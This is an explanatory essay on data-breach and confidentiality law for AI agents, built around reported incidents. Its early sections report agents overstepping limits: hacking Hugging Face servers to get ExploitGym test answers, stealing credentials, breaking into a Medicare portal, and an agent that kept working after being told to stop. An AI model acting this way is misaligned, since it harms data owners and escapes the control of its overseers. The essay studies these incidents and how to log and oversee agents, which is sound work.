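The agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a test in which models try to exploit known security flaws. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, roughly two and a half of them inside Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

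According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Hugging Face said the only customer assets they reached were test solutions in five datasets. Dubach warns against treating those five datasets as the full extent of the intrusion, which also reached an internal database and the company's own secrets. Test solutions aren't normally personal data, though a credential that belongs to a named user may be.

No person probably viewed the data as the agents took it, since OpenAI describes actions "that no human directed". But agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private test data into a public dataset on Hugging Face, where other people could have opened it. This disclosed the data in the ordinary sense, even if nobody opened it.

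Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to internal datasets and credentials. The company was still working out whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data, and promised to contact them directly if so. OpenAI connected its agents to the incident on 20 July, then notified Hugging Face and made a public statement on 21 July. A week later, OpenAI was still notifying the owners of other services on which the agents had used four accounts during the attack. OpenAI says that in two of those accounts the agents only read data.

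Early public descriptions of the incident came from the companies rather than officials. Hugging Face called it an intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, and OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". The FBI declined to comment to Forlini.

### The Medicare portal, June

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes Medicare statistics. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament.

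OpenAI told Services Australia that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials".

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and test runs, so at least one person had presumably seen an account of what the agent did. The published parts of OpenAI's email describe what the model accessed, but not whether staff opened the files it retrieved. OpenAI sent the email to Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. It went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it until the next day. The prime minister's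 office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

The Australian government announced that an OpenAI agent had hacked the Medicare portal and accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "unacceptable" and that the country's signals intelligence agency was still investigating in late September. An OpenAI executive later apologised to members of parliament, according to *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* (White).

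A hack of a government server isn't necessarily a notifiable data breach, though. If OpenAI is right that its agent reached no personal information, the Australian scheme doesn't apply. That depends on the type of data, so the result would be the same if a human hacker had read every file. The case also shows a weakness in these schemes, which generally place the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data. Services Australia could not report an intrusion it hadn't noticed, and although OpenAI knew about it by August, the duty generally wouldn't fall on OpenAI because it was the intruder.

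### The Spanish notification, September

On 14 September, Spain's data protection authority announced its first notification of a breach by an AI agent. *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the agent searched generic files for weaknesses, logged in, and searched the application until it found a flaw, which let it change personal data and access invoices. The authority did not name the organisation or the model.

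A third party was using the agent in this case, so there is less doubt about whose intent counts. The third party may have read the invoices, but the published account doesn't establish whether anyone did, or when the organisation told the people concerned. Francisco Pérez Bes, the authority's deputy director, cautioned that the details came from the organisation's own notification and needed further analysis (Markovic, 2026, *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*).

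The AEPD still classed the event as a notified personal data breach. The title of its *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque* describes the attack as one carried out using an AI agent. On the facts in the notification, the GDPR's definition applies even if nobody read an invoice, because changing personal data is enough.

### The defence that nobody looked

The defence that only an AI agent saw the data usually fails to show that no breach occurred. The GDPR, the HIPAA rules and the Australian scheme all cover unauthorised access, and an agent that opens a file has accessed it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, has considered a similar argument about data sent to the wrong recipient by mistake. If the sender can trust the recipient not to read or misuse the data, the board accepts that the consequences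 may not be severe, but maintains that a breach has still happened. A company should therefore not expect a regulator to ignore a breach because the intruder was software. Under the GDPR, the company must keep an internal record even of a breach too minor to report.

The defence is stronger on the severity of harm. Under the HIPAA rules, improper access counts as a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the information has been compromised. It must consider at least four factors: the type of information, who used or received it, whether anyone "actually acquired or viewed" it, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk. In an example from the health department, an organisation recovers a stolen laptop, and a forensic examination finds that nobody opened the patient records. The organisation may not have to notify anyone.

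An agent that has read the records is in a weaker position than the laptop thief, because it opened them. Its operator could try to use a separate exception for disclosures to someone who could not reasonably have retained the information, such as a patient who immediately hands back the wrong letter. The exception might apply if the operator cleared the agent's context window without saving a transcript, but most agents leave transcripts, so most operators couldn't use it.

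A breach can do less harm if no human reads the data, but how much less depends on the data. A patient may fear that a neighbour will learn of a diagnosis, which is unlikely if only software reads the record and any copy is promptly deleted. A stolen password, however, is as useful to software as to a person. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to get further into Hugging Face's systems, and no person had to see the credentials for this to happen. If an agent changes someone's bank details or blood type, the harm comes from the false record.

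Encryption reduces risk more reliably. Under the GDPR, an organisation doesn't have to tell people about a breach if it had made the data unintelligible to anyone without permission, and American laws make similar exceptions. An agent that copies encrypted files without the key can't read them. The exception doesn't apply if a language model could read the text, because a person could have read it too.

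In the running example, suppose the agent had no permission to open the archive and used a password it found to access all 100,000 messages. A person saw the 12 messages on the investigator's screen, but nobody saw the other 99,988, including the 3 that put people on the watch list. Those three people probably face the greatest risk, so they have a strong claim to be notified even though nobody has read their messages. The organisation could plausibly argue that the risk is low for the 99,600 messages without notes if it had deleted every transcript before anyone opened one.

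### Checking that nobody looked

An investigator testing the claim that no human saw the data has to check every place the data went. The record of an agent's tool calls lists the files it fetched, and the access log for its transcripts lists the employees who opened them. An empty access log is good evidence only if it covers every route to the data, including backups, exports and the screens on which staff watch tests run.

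The data may also leave the operator's systems. According to OpenAI, the agents in the Hugging Face incident used public websites for pasting code, capturing web requests and taking screenshots, and stored data in someone else's account. An investigator would also need records from those services, some of which may not record who viewed a page.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that a model read Medicare patient records, which is weaker than establishing that it read none. How much weight the statement deserves depends on whether the transcripts are complete and how thoroughly OpenAI searched them. Software must have done most of the searching, and it could have missed something. Services Australia could check the claim against its own server logs, but these wouldn't show who at OpenAI had opened the results.

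The transcripts may also contain the data in question, so an investigator who opens one to confirm that nobody has seen a patient's file may become the first person to see it. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident must have read the agents' logs, since OpenAI has published extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI also asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models behaved. A statement that nobody has seen the data therefore needs a date, because it can be true when the company discovers a breach and false a month later.

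Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which referred to stolen credentials. The commercial models it tried first blocked the work because the log was full of attack commands. It then switched to a model it could run on its own machines, which kept the log and the credentials inside the company. However, it still relied on AI to find out what the attacking agent had read.

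Investigators can learn a good deal from file names, times and the accounts that opened each record before anyone opens a transcript. The organisation that lost the data can then supply hashes of its sensitive files, and the operator's software can search for matches. A hash matches only an exact copy of a file, so the search would miss an agent's summary or a single copied paragraph. Searching for distinctive strings, such as a patient number, would find more, but the organisation would have to reveal those strings to the company whose agent broke in. An independent examiner could hold the strings instead and open only the transcripts that matched.

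These checks work only if the transcripts survive. The Spanish data protection authority asks organisations using agents to limit memory and logs, pseudonymise records and set retention periods, according to LetsLaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI*. These limits are sensible for ordinary work, but an operator that applied them automatically after a break-in might erase the only proof of what its agent had read. It could instead encrypt the relevant transcripts and give the key to an outside examiner until the investigation ends.

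Under the HIPAA rules, an organisation that can't demonstrate a low probability of compromise must treat the access as a breach. If the evidence is inconclusive, the hospital or insurer that held the records would therefore have to notify the patients, even if the company whose agent broke in has the missing evidence.

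## Permissions, logs and confidentiality rules for agents

A hospital can decide which files its own agents may open and can record what they do, but it can't control the transcripts of an outside agent that breaks into its systems. Rules on classified information, medical records and legal advice limit who may have access to a file, but they were written mostly with people in mind. Applying them to an agent means deciding whether it is a recipient of the information, a tool of someone entitled to it, or a route by which the information could reach other people.

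### Classified information

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out how US agencies classify and protect national security information. It defines access as "the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information", according to InterPARES Trust's *EO 13526*, a reference entry for archivists. Under this definition, a visitor left alone with an open safe has access even if they don't look inside. The definition is broader than Orin Kerr's exposure test because it doesn't require anything to appear on a screen.

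The order's other conditions largely avoid the question of whether a model can "gain knowledge." Before getting access, a person needs an official finding of eligibility, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know the information. UCMJ Defense, a website on military law, quotes the last condition as a determination that a "prospective recipient requires access" to specific information for a government function. Software can't sign an agreement or lose a clearance. Agencies instead approve a computer system to hold information up to a certain classification level, and clear the people who use or maintain it.

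The agent is a tool, and anyone who could open its transcripts or notes has access to what they contain. An engineer at the model's supplier who could open the logs would need a clearance, even if the engineer never opened them.

This approach works less well when an agent combines sources. Suppose an analyst has a need to know about only one secret programme but uses an agent that reads files on ten. If the agent's answer draws on all ten, the analyst learns about the other nine without opening their files. Combining harmless facts can also reveal a secret, which is why the executive order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items. An agency therefore has to control the agent's answers as well as the files it opens.

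### Health records

HIPAA requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts to limit its use of health information to the "minimum necessary" for the purpose. The hospital must identify which staff need access to which kinds of information, and it can't use a patient's entire record without a specific justification. The rule doesn't limit what a hospital discloses to another provider for treatment.

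HIPAA's security rules define access as "the ability or the means necessary to read, write, modify, or communicate data". That wording doesn't require a human reader. When a hospital's agent opens a record, the hospital is using the record, so the minimum necessary rule applies even if no employee sees the result.

The rule is awkward for agents because they often have to read a record to find out whether it is relevant. A hospital looking for billing fraud could first give the agent only codes, dates and amounts, then let it open clinical notes only for claims that look wrong. This would expose much less patient information, though the agent would miss any fraud that is visible only in the notes.

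The model's supplier has its own duties. A company that stores or processes health information for a hospital is a "business associate", which must sign a contract and follow many of the same rules as the hospital. In 2016 the health department advised that this includes a cloud company that stores only encrypted records and doesn't have the key. So under HIPAA the agent is the hospital's tool, but its supplier can be a recipient of records even if none of its employees can read them.

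### Legal privilege and court orders

Confidential conversations between clients and their lawyers can lose their legal privilege if the client shares them with an outsider. In *United States v. Heppner*, the federal judge Jed Rakoff (2026) considered whether sharing them with an AI model has the same effect. Prosecutors had accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was the target of an investigation, Heppner used Claude to write reports on his possible defence. His lawyers hadn't instructed him to do this, but he typed in some of what they had told him. FBI agents later seized about 31 documents that recorded the exchanges.

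Rakoff gave three reasons why privilege didn't protect the documents:

1. Claude is not a lawyer, and privilege depends on a relationship with a licensed professional who owes the client duties.
2. The exchanges weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' conversations and disclose them to others, including regulators.
3. Heppner wasn't seeking legal advice from Claude, which tells users that it can't provide any. Rakoff thought this point was closer, because Heppner said he had meant to discuss the results with his lawyers.

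Some commentators had compared Claude to a cloud word processor. Rakoff replied that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either. That reply works well for the reports, which had never been privileged, but less well for the advice Heppner already had from his lawyers. A lawyer's letter doesn't normally lose its protection because someone typed it in a cloud program. Security Boulevard's *Perry Machine and the Case of the Privileged Prompt* (2026) makes a similar point about the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis. A lawyer's searches can reveal a whole strategy, yet courts did not find that lawyers waived privilege merely because another company's computers processed them.

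Rakoff held that Heppner had waived any privilege over his lawyers' advice by sharing it with "Claude and Anthropic", as he would have by sharing it with any other third party. Because Rakoff named the model and the company together, the ruling doesn't settle whether the model alone would count as a third party. His reasons on confidentiality concern what the company could do with the text, so they would hardly apply if a law firm ran a model on its own computers. Rakoff also suggested that if lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might have functioned like "a highly trained professional who may act as a lawyer's agent". Courts already extend privilege to some accountants who help lawyers advise their clients.

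A federal court in Michigan took a different view in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, where a plaintiff without a lawyer had used AI to prepare a case. According to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, the court called AI platforms "tools, not persons". The two rulings conflict less than that phrase suggests, because *Warner* was about work product, the protection for material that people prepare for a lawsuit. People usually lose that protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or making it likely that an opponent will get it, and using a chatbot rarely does either.

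In December 2026 a court in Kansas considered an agent that worked on files stored on a person's own computer. Airbnb had sued Alan Tillman over trademarks and had to give him confidential documents for the case. A court order required anyone who "intends to submit" such documents to an AI tool to first certify in writing that they could delete the documents from the tool, that unauthorised people couldn't get at them, and that the tool was secure. Tillman gave OpenAI's Codex agent access to the folder containing the documents without certifying any of this (Robinson 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). He argued that he hadn't uploaded anything, because the files stayed on his own drive.

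Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland held that giving the agent access counted as submission. She permanently barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material but refused to ban AI from the rest of the case. Her ruling is weaker authority on files that an agent could open but never does, because Tillman had admitted that the program reviewed an expert's report. Wieland noted that even his narrower definition of submission covered what he had done.

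Tillman also admitted that he could not certify what happened in "provider-controlled retention or backup systems". Most customers of AI companies are in the same position. Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* describes another court order that addresses this through the supplier's contract, which must bar the supplier from training on the data, limit who else receives it and require deletion on request. The court accepted that this would rule out most free and cheap tools, which could disadvantage people who can't afford a lawyer.

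### How agents get permission

All these rules are easier to apply if the computer system can tell an agent from its user, but often it can't. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up the problem in February 2026, when *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked how organisations should identify agents and control what they open. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST plans a practical guide but is still taking comments, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence").

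The easiest way to give an agent permission is to let it use a person's account. NIST's *Back to the Future* describes how people give agents their passwords, or run agents on their own computers while logged in as themselves. The agent can then open whatever the person can. If an investigator called Alice let the fraud agent use her account, the mail server would record that Alice had opened 100,000 messages, and an overseer couldn't tell which 12 she had read herself.

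NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials, tied to the person or system that runs it. A log can then record that the agent opened a message on Alice's behalf. But an agent that serves a whole company may have more access rights than any one of its users, so it can tell them things they couldn't look up themselves. Booth and colleagues ask how a system should judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether a user may see the combined answer, but they don't yet have a solution.

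An organisation can also grant rights for a single task. With OAuth, a common standard for delegating access, it could work like this:

1. Alice asks for permission for the agent to read ten mailboxes until Friday.
2. The organisation's authorisation server checks that she may grant this and issues a token, a piece of data that represents the permission and its limits.
3. The agent presents the token each time it opens a message, and the mail system refuses any request outside the limits.
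4. The token expires on Friday, or the organisation cancels it earlier.

Short-lived tokens also limit the damage from theft. Anyone who finds an ordinary access key can use it, and NIST warns that organisations often leave keys readable in configuration files and logs.

Narrow limits are hard to set in advance because an agent may not know what it needs until it starts work. If it asks a person about every new folder, the person may start clicking "allow" out of habit. NIST mentions an alternative in which the person approves a plan at the start and the agent asks again only if it needs to depart from the plan.

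Telling an agent to stop doesn't reliably end its access to data. In *Capconvert v. Brown*, a marketing agency accused a former employee of taking trade secrets, and a court temporarily barred him from using the agency's data or any AI agents built with it. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) reports that he told his agent to "Stop working" and to disable its scheduled jobs, but it kept accessing the data, which he blamed on a background process. The judge wrote that his distinction between his own actions and the agent's "rings hollow". Cancelling the agent's credentials and moving the files out of its reach would have been more reliable.

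### The Copilot fault

In January 2026 Microsoft discovered that Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software, was ignoring some confidentiality labels. Companies can label an email as confidential and set a policy that stops Copilot from processing it. According to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, a coding error let Copilot's chat tool read and summarise labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Those folders presumably contained whole threads, including messages from other people, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. Microsoft has since fixed the error.

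Microsoft told ITPro that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". If only human access counts, this is a good defence, because the users had written the emails themselves. But TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* objects that the issue was whether the AI was allowed to process the emails, and the companies' policies did not allow it.

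Both statements can be true because the policies gave Copilot fewer rights than its users. A company might want this even if it trusts its staff, because a summary could lose the original's label and someone could then paste it into a document that other people can open. A mail system should therefore check the user's permission and the agent's separately, and open a message for the agent only if both are allowed to read it. It can't do this if the agent uses the user's account.

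### Four ways to count

Once a system can identify an agent, someone has to decide which of its actions count as access. The table compares how four rules would apply to the fraud search.

| What counts | Messages | Record required | Abuse it misses | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything read | 100,000 | An entry for each message the agent opens | Harmful use, which looks the same as harmless reading | Very heavy if each message needs its own justification; light if software only logs it |
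| Everything retained | 400 | A list of notes, with reasons and deletion dates | An agent that acts on a message at once and keeps nothing | Moderate, but someone has to find every copy |
| Everything shown to a person | 12 | Who opened which message, and when | The three watch-list entries, and any other action without a human reader | Light, since many systems already record this |
| Everything shown or acted on | 15 | The same, plus the messages behind each action | A growing store of notes that nobody has used yet | Moderate, but tracing an action to its causes can be difficult |

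Two of these totals are uncertain. The figure of 400 counts only the messages the agent made notes on. If the operator keeps full transcripts, it has retained all 100,000, and a rule that counts only notes would let it build an archive that goes unrecorded. The figure of 15 assumes that each watch-list entry depends on one message. An invoice may look suspicious only because the agent has compared it with hundreds of ordinary ones, so the agent arguably used those too. A workable rule would have to count the messages that point to a particular person and leave out those used only for comparison.

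Counting only the 12 is the easiest rule to follow, but it is the hardest to defend because it leaves out the people with the most to lose from the search. An organisation could also reduce its total by having the agent act without asking anyone. Counting all 100,000 avoids this, but if one harmless reading triggers the same duties as a watch-list entry, organisations will probably treat those duties as a formality.

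### A graded rule

The duties could instead increase with what the agent does:

- *Reading.* The agent needs a permission that states its purpose, the files it may open, the tools it may use and an end date. The system logs every message it opens.
- *Retention.* To keep a message, or a note about an identifiable person, the agent also needs a recorded reason connected to the purpose, and the organisation sets a deletion date.
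- *Showing or using.* Once a person sees the content or the agent acts on it, the organisation has the same duties as if an employee had read the message.

This approach combines the surveillance court's affirmative-use test with the European idea that interference grows by stages. In the fraud search, the agent would need one permission, 100,000 log entries and 400 reasons for keeping notes. Full human-access duties would apply to 15 messages. Those duties vary by organisation. An intelligence agency might have to justify a query, while a hospital would have to show that it needed the information. For the three people on the watch list, any applicable duty of human review would already require someone to read the messages first.

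The rule would affect the notes most. A note that someone "appears to have a gambling problem" might be relevant to a fraud inquiry if money is missing from that person's department, but the agent would have to give that reason. The agent almost certainly couldn't justify a note about someone's pregnancy. Under a rule that counted only what the agent showed or acted on, both notes could stay on file indefinitely.

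A confidentiality rule that relies on permissions is only as strict as those permissions. An organisation could authorise an agent to read "all company data for security purposes" and log everything accurately without protecting anyone. The permission therefore has to be narrow enough that an outsider could tell whether it covered a particular read, and the agent should need a new permission for each new question.

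It is also hard to say when an agent starts to use a message. If an email counts as used once it guides what the agent reads next, almost every read in an investigation will trigger full duties. One possible test is whether the agent has started searching for a particular person because of what it has read. This test is rough, and an agent could learn a lot about someone before starting such a search.

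Suppliers create a similar problem. Under the definition of access to classified information, a supplier whose staff could open the transcripts already has access to all 100,000 messages. For ordinary company email, treating the supplier like a HIPAA business associate would make more sense. The supplier would need a contract and limits on its staff, and the duties that apply when a person is shown a message would begin if one of its employees opened one.

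A graded rule can't replace the Fourth Amendment, under which police conduct either is a search or isn't. But lawmakers and agencies could add such a rule to existing warrant requirements, and companies could adopt one themselves.

### What the log should contain

The log has to let someone check each stage of the rule without repeating the content of the messages. For the fraud search, it might have these fields:

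| Field | What it records | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its identity, model version and settings | Distinguishes the agent from its user |
| Responsible person | The investigator and the organisation | Shows who answers for the search |
| Permission | Purpose, mailboxes, tools and end date | Lets software find reads outside the limits |
| Instruction | The original request and every later change | Shows what the agent was looking for |
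| Message | The mail system's reference number and any confidentiality label | Identifies the message without copying it |
| Event | The time, and whether the agent opened all or part of the message | Shows how much the agent read |
| Outcome | Passed over, noted, shown, acted on or sent elsewhere | Determines which duties apply |
| Recipient | Any person, company or system that received the content or a result | Allows someone to trace disclosures |
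| Reason | Why the agent kept or used the message | Can be compared with the purpose |
| Deletion | When each copy is due to go, and when it went | Supports a later claim that nothing remains |

The first four fields apply to the whole search, so the system needs to record them only once unless they change. Commercial products already record much of the rest. Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* lists the time of each interaction, the service involved, the files Copilot accessed and their sensitivity labels.

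The instruction is easy to overlook. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a case in which an expert witness's team used AI prompts to choose which documents she reviewed. The judge held that the other side was entitled to see the prompts because they were part of the basis for her opinions, but nobody had kept a complete record of them. An overseer of the fraud search would have the same difficulty without the instruction, because "passed over" means little unless the overseer knows what the agent was looking for.

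The mail system should write the log entries, because an agent could leave something out of its own account. Even then, the log may have gaps. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes a flaw that reportedly let Copilot users summarise files without creating an audit entry until Microsoft fixed it in August 2025.

Booth and colleagues also ask how to make logs tamper-proof. One established method is to store a hash of the previous entry in each new entry. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, which reveals the change. The operator could still rewrite the whole log from that point on, so it should regularly send the latest hash to an outside body.

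### Who may read the log

The people who run a search shouldn't be free to browse its log, since a list of the messages an agent flagged shows where to find other people's secrets. Security staff need the times, permissions and outcomes, but they rarely need to know which message a reference number belongs to. An independent reviewer, such as a data protection officer or a surveillance commissioner, should be able to look that up, and the system should log the reviewer's access too.

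The people whose messages the agent read have a claim to see the log entries about them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a former employee of Pankki S, a Finnish bank, who had also been its customer and wanted to know which colleagues had looked at his data. The Court held that he was entitled to know when and why they had looked, but not normally who they were. An agent has no privacy to protect, so there is less reason to withhold its identity. In a secret investigation, people may have to wait until disclosure would no longer warn a suspect, and the independent reviewer would have to check the log for them in the meantime.

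### Objections

The most obvious objection is that nobody could read such a log. Storage is not the problem, since 100,000 entries at 200 bytes each take up only 20 megabytes. The system would also log a message when the agent fetches it, not each time the model reprocesses the text.

People can't check that many entries by hand, though, and sampling helps only with common faults. A random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including an improper read if 1% of the reads are improper, but only about a 0.9% chance if 3 of the 100,000 are. A random check would therefore probably miss an employee who uses an agent to spy on one colleague. Software can compare every entry with the permission and report any read outside the ten mailboxes. It can't easily detect misuse of messages inside them, so reviewers should check all the messages that the agent showed or acted on, which are a smaller group.

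Another objection is that the log becomes a new store of sensitive data. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* warns that putting the full content of Copilot conversations in a general audit log would seriously violate users' privacy, and that anyone who took over an administrator's account could collect company secrets from it. Recording reference numbers instead of text removes most of this risk, but an entry can still be revealing if it shows that an agent kept a note on a message to a cancer clinic. The organisation can encrypt the most sensitive fields, keep the key elsewhere and delete the log when the time for complaints has passed. Some risk will remain, because the log has to reveal something about people to be useful for checking what happened to them.

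The recorded reasons may also be worthless. The EU directive on police data requires systems to log the justification when officers consult personal data. The UK dropped that requirement from its version in 2025, and the government argued that someone who misuses a database is unlikely to record the real reason. Similarly, a language model can produce a plausible reason for keeping almost anything, which may not be why it kept the note. Recorded reasons are therefore weak evidence of good faith, but a reviewer can still test them. If the agent says it kept a message because of a duplicate invoice, the reviewer can check whether there is one.

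The strongest objection is that these duties could discourage machine-only review that protects people. Anthropic's Clio, described in December 2024, is a system for studying how people use Claude without staff reading their conversations. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. The system then discards groups that are too small and checks the descriptions for private information. Staff might learn that many people ask for help with job applications, for example, without seeing anyone's application. Anthropic has also used Clio to find networks of accounts producing spam.

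Every conversation in a group contributes to the results that staff see. If that counted as showing each conversation to a person, Anthropic might have full human-access duties for a million conversations, and it could find it easier to have employees read a small sample instead, which would be worse for the people in the sample. The graded rule therefore needs an exception for results about groups, provided the organisation has tested whether anyone could trace them to an individual.

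Clio also shows that logging every read can do harm. An entry linking a user's conversation to the group "people asking about bankruptcy" would restore the connection the system is designed to remove. For this kind of work, the log should describe the whole run: the question, the number and source of the conversations, and the smallest group that staff could see. But nobody could later use that log to confirm whether Clio had read a particular person's conversation. If staff trace a suspicious group back to individual accounts, as Anthropic allows for some safety work, the exception should end, and the full duties should apply to every conversation they open and every account they suspend.
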